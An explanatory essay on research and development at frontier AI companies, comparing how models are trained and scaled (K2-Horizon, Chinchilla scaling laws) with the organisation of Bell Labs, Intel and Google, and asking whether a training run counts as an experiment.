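# Research and development at frontier AI companies, where training the model makes the product

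## How a frontier model is made, and what research and development mean

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at the leading edge of capability. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine what text, code or action it produces for a given input. A program sets the weights over weeks or months by feeding the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce them. One continuous computation of this kind is called a training run. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts.

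Training a model produces a file of weights. The company's staff can study it, because nobody knew in advance exactly what a network of that size and training would be able to do. The company can also load the same file onto its servers and charge people to use it. One expensive computation therefore yields both a research result and a product, and it is not obvious whether to call the work research, development or manufacture. The division was clearer at the American telephone company AT&T, where Bell Labs did the research and development and a sister company, Western Electric, made the equipment. Whether a frontier developer has any such division depends on what happens at each step of making a model.

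### From trial runs to release

Frontier developers disclose little about those steps. The fullest recent account comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a project in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models with their data, logs and 380 checkpoints (saved versions of the weights). The largest has about 375 billion weights, of which some 23 billion are active on any one token (a word or a piece of one). This model competes with other freely downloadable models, so the project is a better guide to the order of work at a frontier developer than to the scale. The team also counts its failures, which is unusual. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, criticizes published reports for showing only what worked.

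Work starts small. Pre-training, the first and broadest stage, takes most of the computing, and a developer that discovers at the end that it chose badly cannot cheaply begin again. So it makes its main choices on models small enough to throw away. One thing the K2 Team needed to know was the learning rate, meaning how far each correction moves the weights. They tried many rates on small models of different sizes and found that the best rate fell roughly as

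$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-1/2},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights active on each token. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 27 times as many active weights as the smallest, so the rule asks for a rate about 5.2 times lower. The team set it 5.7 times lower.

Some of these decisions rest on weaker evidence. The team also tested the batch size, the amount of text that goes into each correction, at three small model widths. Halving the batch size cut the error on the training text by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. On text the models had not trained on, the error fell by about 1 per cent at one width and by less than half a per cent at another, and rose very slightly at the third. The team still halved the batch size for the 375-billion-weight model.

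Choosing the data can take thousands of trials. For *LinMix* (2026), a method for deciding how much text to draw from each kind of source, researchers trained about 7,000 tiny models to predict which blend would suit larger ones. Each of the smallest models took 0.2 GPU-hours to train (a GPU is the type of chip used for training), while one of the larger models, with 4 billion weights, took about 1,700.

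Developers mostly reuse the architecture, the wiring of the network, from earlier models, and they try out changes where a failure would matter less. The K2 Team used a new attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, in a 36-billion-weight model but not in the largest one. The new design scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four benchmarks than a conventional 32-billion-weight model trained on the same data, while using about a seventh as many active weights. The team then released both models, so the 36-billion-weight one was a finished model as well as a trial of the architecture.

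*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final training run, the one that produces a model with a name, as the last step of a long exploration. The company first runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training text, and trains whole models that it never releases. In every case where Denain and Wu could make an estimate, the final runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending.

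Most decisions have been made by the time the large run begins, though the developer may still have to intervene. The network learns to predict the next token in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, and changed the mix of data after step 210,000. Forty times, the team also discarded recent progress and went back to a checkpoint older than the latest one, nearly always because the error had suddenly jumped. At one point the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and got through only after the team went back another 500 steps. During these weeks the developer mainly learns whether the predictions from the small trials hold at full size.

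Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training, using smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the word has no standard definition. The paper treats training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the weights produced by the previous phase. This description does not identify a point at which the model becomes a product. For K2-Horizon, mid-training increased the length of text that the largest model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. It also added records of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) at work to the training data.

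Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent. In part of this stage, the model learns to imitate good examples. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five separate specialists from one checkpoint, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. They then merged the specialists' weights into a single model, and the merge took minutes. In tests, the merged model performed poorly with unfamiliar agent software, so the team trained it further on demonstrations. The whole stage lasted 13.3 days.

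Post-training is short enough that a developer can repeat it. The makers of another open model, *Olmo 3* (2025), ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. The best of several post-training attempts can become the model that people use, whereas a small pre-training trial is discarded once it has informed the large run.

Developers evaluate a model throughout training to decide whether to continue, go back, change the data or stop. The results are hard to interpret, partly because the value of a checkpoint from the middle of training depends on what later training can make of it. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) therefore evaluates mid-training by running all of post-training. Its early measures, which took less compute, improved with mid-training, but they tracked the final results too loosely to guide decisions. Scores from a single checkpoint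 can also mislead. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 500-million-weight model seemed to gain 2.93 points on a grammar test at one checkpoint, but the average over six checkpoints was a loss of 0.28 points. Averages over many tasks were much steadier, moving by at most 0.3 points.

Once a checkpoint seems good enough, staff can start using it, which is called internal deployment. This may happen long before a public release or never lead to one. The company decides who may use the model and with what tools, and learns how it performs on real work rather than tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about this step.

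To release a model, the developer builds a system around it, with a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests, and decides whether customers may download the weights or only send requests to the model. Running the model for customers is called inference. The developer also learns a good deal about the model after release, because earlier tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use. User feedback and performance records then go into the next round of training, which can start from the existing weights and avoid most of the cost of pre-training. The training run that led to a release can also continue afterward. After the first release of Olmo 3, its developers continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

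### Basic research, applied research and experimental development

The usual definitions of research and development (R&D) come from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. National statisticians use the manual to measure R&D spending. It sets tests for what counts as R&D, then divides the work that passes into three types.

Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". An example in AI is *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). It studies how language models pick up word forms and meanings during training, and no product release depends on the answer. The study examines saved checkpoints of open models, including 27 from the Pythia model family, from the untrained network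 at step 0 to step 143,000.

Applied research is also original investigation in search of new knowledge, but it is "directed primarily towards a specific, practical aim or objective". *LinMix* fits this definition well because it trains thousands of tiny models to choose a better blend of data for the next large one, while also producing some knowledge about how data shapes a network.

Experimental development is systematic work that draws on research and practical experience, produces additional knowledge, and aims at new or better products or processes. The K2 Team's last round of post-training is an example. The team found a weakness in the merged model, used a known technique to address it, and produced a better model and some knowledge of what had been wrong.

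The same training run can contribute to all three of the OECD's types of research and development. The OECD distinguishes the types by the expected use of the results. Its manual recommends asking, for each project, how soon anyone could apply the results and across how wide a range of fields. The types don't have to follow one another in order. Development can inform basic research, and essentially the same staff in the same unit sometimes do all three. A developer's work can therefore still fit the OECD's categories even if its researchers also build the product.

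In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes disagreed with Vannevar Bush, whose report *Science, the Endless Frontier* had set basic and applied science against each other after the Second World War. Stokes argued that understanding and usefulness are separate aims, and that a project can have both. *Speaking Frankly*, a post on the chemistry blog The Sceptical Chymist, lays out his scheme as a square. The physicist Niels Bohr is in the corner for seeking understanding without thought of use, and Thomas Edison is in the corner for seeking use alone. Louis Pasteur, whose work on practical problems laid the foundations of microbiology, sought both. Stokes called Pasteur's kind of work use-inspired basic research.

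A small study inside *K2-Horizon* is a fair candidate for that corner. The team tested whether the size of the corrections to the weights gives warning before the error jumps. They modelled the chance of a jump at each step and found a signal only in the ten steps just before it, where a rise of one standard deviation in correction size (on a logarithmic scale) nearly doubled the odds. Corrections before those ten steps added no measurable signal, so the team did not get the early warning they wanted. The study produced knowledge about how large networks train, which engineers sought because jumps waste expensive computing.

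The OECD partly answers Stokes with its category of "oriented basic research", which seeks a broad base of knowledge in the expectation that it will help with present or future problems. But the OECD's manual still classifies a project by its primary purpose, whereas Stokes's scheme lets it have two purposes without ranking them. Stokes also did not think that everyone should work like Pasteur. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* stresses that he was refuting the idea that research flows only from basic to applied, and did not place one quadrant above the others. That a training run serves both understanding and use is therefore weak evidence of anything new. A LessWrong post titled *Pasteur's Quadrant* makes a similar point about the transistor, whose development cycled rapidly between basic and applied research.

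### The claim that the stages have merged

The claim that research and development have merged at frontier developers means only that the work has two purposes, unless we specify which things have merged. The claim has three versions, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Research has merged with development. The work that produces new knowledge is the same work that improves the product, so a company could not stop one and carry on with the other.
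2. Development has merged with manufacture. The run that completes the design also makes the thing for sale, and no separate factory stage follows.
3. One group of people and machines does all of it, with no department, budget or set of chips reserved for a single stage.

The claim that research and development merge is about projects. It fails to the extent that people can do useful research on models without improving one for sale, as the study of language acquisition did with other people's checkpoints. It is stronger if some findings appear only at full scale, because then only a company already paying for a product can afford to look for them.

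Whether development has merged with manufacture depends largely on what "manufacture" means when the product is a file. If it means producing the weights, the final training run does that once. If it means supplying each customer with what they pay for, inference fits better, because each answer requires its own computation, and inference happens after the training run.

The claim about one group concerns how a company is organised, and staff lists and chip allocations would largely settle it. A company could keep everyone in one team and still identify which of its projects were basic research. It could also divide its staff into strict departments, and development and manufacture would still merge if every department's work went into the same final training run.

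## What Bell Labs kept apart, and earlier firms that did not

People often describe Bell Labs as a place where a telephone company paid brilliant scientists to follow their curiosity, with inventions as a by-product. The description has some basis. In Physics Today's *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's gold standard for innovation?*, a former researcher recalls that everyone in their part of the organisation could research whatever they wanted. Physics Today's *New York Times profiles Bell Labs ivory tower with a factory downstairs* quotes a passage in which Jon Gertner, a journalist who has written a history of Bell Labs, once argued that the teams behind the transistor, the laser and the solar cell were seeking understanding, not profits.

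Most Bell Labs staff did not do research. Noll (2015), in *Memories*, an account of his years there in the 1960s, calls Bell Labs primarily a development organisation. It had over 14,000 employees in 1965, and only about 6 per cent of them belonged to the Research Area, the division for long-term science. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, puts research at 15 per cent of the professional scientists and engineers, who made up a third of a staff of about 11,000. His 500 or so researchers were therefore less than 5 per cent of all staff. The other 85 per cent of the professionals developed particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the military.

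*The Boring Part of Bell Labs* (2025), an interview with a former engineer, describes some of that work. The engineer worked on private branch exchanges, the small telephone exchanges that companies kept in their own buildings because sending internal calls through the public network cost more. Some development staff also did what most people would call research. Noll mentions a human-factors group in a development area that studied practical questions such as how to order the digits on a push-button telephone. Research took about 12 per cent of the Bell Labs budget, and some of that money went to advanced development areas outside the Research Area.

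AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925, mostly by taking the engineering department out of Western Electric, which kept the manufacturing. Restrictions on the land at Bell Labs' headquarters in Murray Hill, New Jersey, even ruled out manufacturing there. But the factories mattered a great deal to what Bell Labs achieved. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, says that an invention counted as an innovation only after people had designed it for production, manufactured it and put it into use. In a passage reproduced on the technology news site Slashdot, he suggests that the secret of Bell Labs was its structure, which connected research to a huge manufacturing division and then to a working telephone network.

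### Kelly's three areas

Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became director of research in 1936 and was president from 1951 to 1959, did more than anyone to shape that structure. As a young man he had worked on every stage of vacuum tubes, from research through development to manufacture. These glass amplifiers kept long-distance calls audible, and his group raised their working life from 1,000 hours to 80,000.

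Kelly explained his scheme in several texts, including a 1950 lecture published as "Bell Telephone Laboratories—an example of an institute of creative technology". *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975), a memoir by a colleague, collects many of his statements about it. Kelly complained that even well-informed Americans heard too much about research and mass production and too little about the steps in between. He divided the work before manufacture into three areas.

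The area furthest from the factory was research and fundamental development, which Kelly called "non-scheduled". Researchers looked for new knowledge, materials and methods. Fundamental development built up the technical knowledge engineers needed before they could design anything specific with a new discovery. Kelly left this work unscheduled too because, as Pierce explains, nobody could predict when a device based on a really new idea would work, or judge its value before trying it in practice.

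The systems engineering staff studied the telephone network and new research findings, chose the development projects, and set a technical plan and an economic target for each one. They made up about 10 per cent of the scientific and technical staff. Kelly drew them largely from research, development and network operations, and he wanted them to be objective because they appraised other people's work. In 1948 he gave them the further role of working alongside the developers during a project and reporting on it. Some took this as a responsibility to control the course of development.

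Most of the engineers worked on specific development and design, which followed a set programme. They built a laboratory model, tested and modified it, then built a preproduction model and tried it in the field. They completed the final design only after that trial, and Western Electric manufactured it.

Kelly wanted all basic research in one unit, or at most next to closely related applied research, under managers who were expert researchers. He thought its staff should have the freedoms of university scientists, and that other people should look after the budgets, workshops and typists. He believed most companies could profitably spend at least 10 per cent of their research and development budgets on basic research.

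Kelly's argument for the divisions was partly about speed. Before Bell Labs began to develop the Nike antiaircraft missile, a planning study found that the necessary knowledge existed except in one area of radar. Bell Labs did not take on the missile project until researchers had solved the radar problem, and the finished system closely matched the original plan. Kelly said he knew of other large military projects that had mixed research with specific development, probably to save time, and had lost time instead. He did not name them in the passage Pierce quotes, and he was defending an organisation he had largely designed, so his account is suggestive evidence at best. The reasoning is still sensible, because if one part of a system depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, the engineers working on the other parts may have to redo their designs when the knowledge arrives.

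### Links across the divisions

Divisions like these can leave each group ignorant of what the others need. Bell Labs reduced this risk by moving people between kinds of work. Fundamental development drew some of its staff from researchers who preferred engineering. Engineers and scientists could also spend a few months at a local telephone company, see how the work was done, and come back with ideas for doing it better.

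The larger gap was between the designers and the factories, which belonged to a separate company, Western Electric. In 1943 Kelly outlined a plan for branch laboratories, and Bell Labs eventually put laboratories for final development at the factories. Designers there still worked for Bell Labs but were close to the people who would make their devices. Pierce adds that the branches avoided concentrating too many staff in a few central places and gave each field of development some independence.

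Jack Morton, an engineer who led the development of the transistor and later became a vice-president, turned this practice into a general rule. He argued that managers should put two groups in the same place but different organisations, or in the same organisation but different places. If the groups were separated in both ways, knowledge would not move between them, and if they were separated in neither, the urgent needs of one would take over the work of the other.

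Research and fundamental development at Murray Hill had separate managers but shared buildings. A development group at a distant branch laboratory belonged to the same company as the Murray Hill staff, while the factory staff next to it had a different employer. So at each step people could either walk over and ask a question or have a common manager settle a disagreement, but no factory manager could order a physicist to drop a long project and fix that month's production problem.

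### How the transistor reached the factory

The transistor, Bell Labs' most famous invention, shows how the divisions worked in practice. It is a small amplifier made from a semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon that conducts electricity less well than a metal. By the 1930s, as Nelson recounts, workers at Bell Labs had learned that adding traces of different elements to silicon produced two types of crystal, which passed current in opposite directions at a metal contact.

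Many scientists already hoped to build a semiconductor amplifier, and they mostly reasoned by analogy with the vacuum tube. Adding a grid to a tube that let current through in one direction had turned it into an amplifier, so they thought a grid in a semiconductor might do the same. But the active layer was so thin that inserting anything was very difficult. Their understanding of the material was also incomplete. Current in a semiconductor is carried both by electrons and by "holes", gaps that behave like positive charges. One kind usually far outnumbers the other, and scientists had concentrated on the majority, but the transistor depends on both.

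Bell Labs began a new programme of semiconductor research in 1946. On 16 December 1947 its researchers observed amplification in a device that MIT Technology Review describes as two strips of gold foil on a plastic wedge, pressed against a slab of germanium. The contacts were about 50 microns apart. Holes created under one contact drifted to the other and lowered the resistance there, so a signal at one could control a larger current at the other. The researchers demonstrated the device to executives a week later, and Bell Labs announced it in the summer of 1948.

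Bell Labs made the first handover, from research to development, almost at once. Kelly wanted his scientists to go on doing research, so a closely associated group was formed for fundamental development, to learn what engineers would need to know to design transistors for many different uses. According to Sparks's *Jack Andrew Morton*, Morton led the team that developed the first economically and technically feasible transistor and introduced it to manufacture. Engineers needed a simple electrical model of the transistor before they could design circuits around it, and Morton proposed the first widely used one. He also saw very early how much performance depended on making each device from a single crystal, and enthusiastically backed work on such crystals. This development work also produced a good deal of new knowledge about semiconductors.

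The second handover was to Western Electric, which began making transistors of the original type at its plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania, in 1951. That same year, Bell Labs announced the junction transistor, which was better in most ways. The researchers could move on to the new design because someone else had taken over making the earlier one reliable. But this also meant that Western Electric was starting to produce something that would soon be out of date.

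Understanding why a transistor amplified was not enough to mass-produce uniform ones, and manufacturing remained difficult long afterwards. In 1962 Nelson still described quality control in transistor production as a serious problem, and vacuum tubes were outselling transistors by roughly two to one in dollars.

Kelly's divisions separated people's duties and deadlines much more than their motives, and scientists at Bell Labs cared about practical uses as well as understanding. William Shockley, one of the three men who later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, credited his early ideas for a semiconductor amplifier to new theories about how current behaved in copper oxide and to Kelly's encouragement to look for devices useful in the telephone business. In Stokes's terms, set out in the previous section, this is use-inspired basic research. The Roots of Progress' *Shuttling between science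 and invention* concludes from Nelson's study that neither the research nor the researchers fell neatly into "basic" or "applied". Lenfle (2019), in *'Out of the dusty labs'. Really?*, goes further and calls isolated research at Bell Labs a myth.

### What the separation bought, and what it cost

Bell Labs gave its semiconductor researchers time to ask what the charges in the material were doing, and they turned out to need the answer. A group that had to improve that year's amplifier would have had good reason to keep trying to fit a grid into a crystal, or to go back to vacuum tubes.

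*How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* describes a rough guess by James Fisk, who followed Kelly as president, at the odds that a research question would pay off. He supposed that about 10 per cent of scientific problems were interesting, and that 1 or 2 per cent of those would prove relevant to Bell's work. A researcher who picked interesting problems at random would therefore rarely choose a relevant one. Fisk knew the figures were arbitrary, but they explain why managers gave researchers a lot of freedom and still tried to steer them towards promising areas. The researcher who remembered being free to study anything may have been describing this kind of gentle steering.

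The separation made it harder to get results from research into manufacturing. The transistor took nearly four years to get from the laboratory to the factory. It's hard to say how much of that was due to the organisation, because making reliable crystals would have taken any company a long time. Kelly's branch laboratories are better evidence, because he is unlikely to have moved designers to the factories if it had been easy to transfer designs from Murray Hill.

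Pierce, who admired Kelly, thought the arrangement relied heavily on good leadership. He warned that under weak leaders, research can easily drift from the company's purposes and be ignored by the rest of the company. Systems engineers can lose touch with both research and the factory. Kelly could bridge those gaps by knowing the work himself and insisting that people cooperate, but Pierce says even Kelly found it hard.

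### Intel puts development in the factory

Gordon Moore worked for Shockley, who had left Bell Labs to start a semiconductor company, and then ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, where the research laboratory was separate from the factories. In his 1996 essay *Some Personal Perspectives on Research in the Semiconductor Industry*, Moore recalled that new processes became harder to transfer from the laboratory to the factories as Fairchild grew. One reason was that the manufacturing engineers had become more capable, so they had their own ideas and were less willing to accept the laboratory's processes unchanged.

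When Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968, they decided not to have a separate research laboratory. Intel's engineers developed new processes in the production facility. Production was less efficient because trials took up equipment that could have been making chips for sale, but a process that worked no longer had to move to a different building and a different group of people. In Morton's terms, Intel had two bonds between development and production, a shared location and a shared organisation, and no barrier.

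Moore was open about how this changed research. Intel followed what he called Noyce's principle of minimum information, under which an engineer guesses the answer to a problem and pursues that guess as far as possible. If it fails, the engineer learns just enough to make a better guess. Once the process works, the engineer stops investigating, even if nobody fully understands why it works. Bell Labs had paid a research staff to keep investigating past that point.

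Intel could work this way because other people were doing the science. The transistor had come from Bell Labs, and Moore acknowledged that the semiconductor industry owed much to the central research laboratories of large companies. Intel also relied on university research and hired people trained at universities. A company in that position can do little basic research itself without running out of ideas, at least while somebody else keeps paying for it. Moore wondered where the industry would get its research as the big corporate laboratories declined.

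Kelly thought that mixing research with development wasted time, and Moore thought that separating them did, but they were mostly talking about different situations. The Nike engineers lacked a piece of knowledge that the missile needed to work, and skill in a factory would not have supplied it. Intel was usually improving a process that already worked, and its engineers had a fair idea of what to try next. The factory was a good place to learn for that kind of problem, because the fault they were trying to fix might not show up anywhere else.

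### Google lets researchers write the product

*Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (2012), by Alfred Spector, Peter Norvig and Slav Petrov, who worked on research at Google, describes a different way of merging the work. Google had a research organisation but did not reserve research for that group or keep the group away from products. Typically one team would explore an idea, write the software, and help to run the resulting service. Researchers often wrote production-quality code, or close to it, from the beginning. Long projects were meant to proceed in shorter steps, each ending in something measurable.

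Spector, Norvig and Petrov argued that this let researchers run experiments on real services at enormous scale, which a separate laboratory could not offer. A physicist at Murray Hill could not quickly test an idea by changing a few thousand telephone calls. Google teams working on translation or speech recognition could use the company's data and computers to see whether an idea helped users. If it did, much of the software for the product already existed.

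The arrangement favours questions that a team can divide into useful steps. If a problem will give no usable result for ten years, the team has little to show at each stage, and its other duties compete for its time. Google did not give up as much basic research as Intel did, since its staff published widely and some had considerable freedom. But it also looked to universities for longer-term work, which it supported with grants, fellowships and visiting positions.

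Frontier developers that put researchers and engineers in one team, or give the same people both jobs, are doing what Intel did in 1968 and Google described in 2012. Even Bell Labs had researchers in its development areas. If AI has changed how research relates to production, the change must be in the work itself rather than in how companies organize their staff.

### What is different about training a model

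Bell Labs mostly passed knowledge from one stage to the next, through papers, drawings, circuit models and people. The gold-foil transistor of 1947 never went into a telephone exchange. Engineers made a laboratory model, a preproduction model and a final design, and the factory made new devices from that design. In AI training, by contrast, the weights themselves pass from phase to phase, and people eventually use them. The K2 Team could release its 36-billion-weight trial model without building it again.

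Intel's engineers tested a process on the same equipment that made chips for sale, but they still had to make each chip separately. At Google, a researcher's prototype could grow into the finished service, and copying the program cost almost nothing. Frontier AI companies also lack a separate factory stage, which sets them apart from makers of telephones and microchips but is normal in software.

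Developers of a trained model know less about what they have made than programmers of ordinary software do. A programmer writes the instructions and can usually change one part and trace the effect, whereas training sets a model's weights. Semiconductor engineers were also sometimes puzzled by their devices, and Google's engineers could not predict everything that users would do, but neither group had to discover its product's main abilities by testing it.

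A failed change also cost Google little, because it could try the change on a small share of its users and withdraw it. A frontier developer can't undo a final training run as cheaply, so it keeps part of Kelly's method. Kelly held back the Nike project until researchers had solved the radar problem, and a frontier developer holds back the large run until it has results from small models. The research still comes first, even when the same people do both jobs. The method fails when a problem appears only at full size, because by then the developer has already started to make the product.

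Research tools have also changed. Noll remembers that nearly every engineer at Bell Labs wanted an oscilloscope on its own cart, but they were expensive and people had to share. Giving one to a physicist did not reduce the telephone service available to customers. Frontier developers use similar chips for experiments, final training runs and inference, so a chip used for one is unavailable for the others. Google's researchers also shared computers with its services, but a large AI experiment needs far more of them. Kelly could protect a researcher's time by keeping production managers away, but someone who wants to study a large model for its own sake may also need thousands of chips that the company could use to train its next product or serve its customers.

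## In what sense a training run is an experiment

Frontier developers try ideas on small models first to avoid risking untested ideas on the large one, and those trials look like experiments. It is harder to say whether the large run is also an experiment, though the phrase "the training run is the experiment" presupposes that it is. If it were, a developer could not make its product without doing research, and research and production would be about as fully merged as they could be.

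In everyday speech, an experiment is anything people try in order to see what happens, so every training run is one. A stricter definition with three requirements is more useful here. First, the people running the experiment could have stated its question beforehand. Second, it includes a controlled comparison between at least two cases that differ in the thing being studied and in as little else as possible. Third, the result was uncertain enough that an informed person could sensibly have bet on either answer.

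### The small runs

The K2 Team's batch size trials meet all three criteria for an experiment. The team asked whether smaller batches would help, compared small models trained with different batch sizes, and could not have known the answer beforehand.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind ran a cleaner trial on a bigger question, how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had favoured size. Under its rule, a developer with ten times the computing would make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues thought that size and text should grow at the same rate. For one modest amount of computing, the old rule gave a model of about 4.7 billion weights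 and theirs gave one of about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rates and network proportions, and the smaller one did better.

The 2020 rule also came from experiments, but they did not control for how the learning rate changed during training. Developers normally lower this rate gradually during a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest point about when the data runs out. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the earlier researchers used the same schedule for every model, however long it trained. Results measured partway through the schedule therefore came from models whose learning rate was still too high, which made short training look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues think this is partly why the rule favoured larger models. Many of the earlier models were also tiny, with fewer than 100 million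 weights. Meanwhile, several developers had built models with 175 billion to 530 billion weights and trained each on only about 300 billion tokens.

In each of these cases the experiment is a set of runs, because a single run gives only one model and one set of measurements, with nothing to compare them to. The 7,000 tiny models behind *LinMix* are better described as parts of one large experiment than as 7,000 experiments. So even for small models, the phrase "the training run is the experiment" is slightly inaccurate.

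### How small runs predict a large one

Developers use many of their small runs to forecast how a large one will turn out. A scaling law is a formula for making such forecasts, usually of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average, over all the tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven.

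Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the best-known formula, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test their conclusions:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term with $D$ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks as the developer adds more.

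To find the constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and recorded the size, the number of tokens and the final loss of each. A computer search then looked for the five constants that brought the formula closest to all those losses. With the constants in hand, anyone can put in the size and data of a model that does not exist yet. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the published constants give

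$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

Those are the dimensions of Chinchilla. DeepMind had already used roughly the same amount of computing to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99. Its size term is about 0.03 lower than Chinchilla's because it has four times as many weights, but its data term is about 0.09 higher because it was trained on much less text.

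The formula's constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered the data for 240 of the original runs from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot. The formula fitted those runs badly with its printed constants, partly because the original paper had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28. The computer search for the constants had also stopped before reaching the best values, as a lead author of the original study confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the original paper's narrow margins of error would have required about 600,000 runs.

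For the worked case, the two sets of constants compare as follows.

| Part of the loss | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an ideal predictor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals are close, but a developer would draw different conclusions from them. For a fixed amount of computing, the best division between model size and text is where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}$ equals $\beta B/D^{\beta}$, because shifting a little computing from one to the other then makes no difference. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which seem to show that a developer should have used a smaller model and more text, at about 70 tokens per weight. The corrected constants give 0.028 for both, which fits the 20 tokens per weight that DeepMind used. DeepMind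 avoided the mistake because Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best division by two other methods, and both gave about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the study's key results also hold under three different ways of counting a model's weights.

Fitting old runs well is easier than predicting new ones. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to only those of the original Chinchilla runs that used less computing, then tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much. The predictions became noticeably worse. They propose a replacement that also accounts for batch size. It did better in their own tests on computing budgets up to 1,000 times larger, though none of their models had more than about 2 billion weights. *Skaling* (2026) offers another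 formula, but how much it improves on Chinchilla's depends heavily on which runs are used for fitting. Far beyond the fitted runs, its error was 1.57 against 9.82 for Chinchilla's in one comparison, and 2.32 against 2.46 in another.

Even so, *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which examines the difficulties of estimating scaling laws, still describes the Chinchilla approach as widely used. The way developers use its results has changed more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer with many customers also has to pay for inference, so it may train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends. The K2 Team used about 40 tokens for each weight of its largest model, or some 650 for each weight active on any one token. Neither figure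 is exactly comparable with Chinchilla's, because Chinchilla used all its weights on every token. But developers now use their small runs to find out which model will be cheap enough to serve, as well as which will have the lowest loss, so commercial aims now affect how they design the experiments.

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how Microsoft AI worked this way. The team used a framework built around scaling to make pre-training decisions for a model with about a trillion weights, 35 billion of them active at a time. It describes its real achievement as a "hill-climbing machine", a process for improving one model after another. The team also reports long gains from reinforcement learning that are steady on a logarithmic scale, which suggests parts of post-training are becoming predictable too.

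### How much is left to find out

Large training runs used to be riskier and more uncertain. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* quotes a recollection that the best-known developers "gambled and bet the farm" on scaling laws before anyone had proved them.

By 2023 OpenAI had much less. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company describes predicting the final loss of GPT-4, then its largest model, from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. The formula was simpler than Chinchilla's, with computing as its only input:

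$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI says the prediction was highly accurate, and its graph shows GPT-4 on the predicted curve. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method. OpenAI says it wanted the forecast because tuning a run of that size by trial and error is impractical, so a developer needs methods that behave the same way at every scale.

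A developer learns little from a run it can forecast this well. A team that considers two outcomes equally likely gains one bit of information by learning which is true. A team that is already 95 per cent sure of one outcome gains about 0.29 bits on average, and roughly three-quarters of that comes from the small chance that it is wrong. Developers prefer their large runs to be predictable, and as their forecasting improves, those runs have less of the uncertainty that an experiment needs.

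Controlled comparison is also difficult with a large run. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once, so there is no second model trained with one thing changed. The same run is usually not repeated either. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the weights, and nobody can tell from one run how much of the result was luck.

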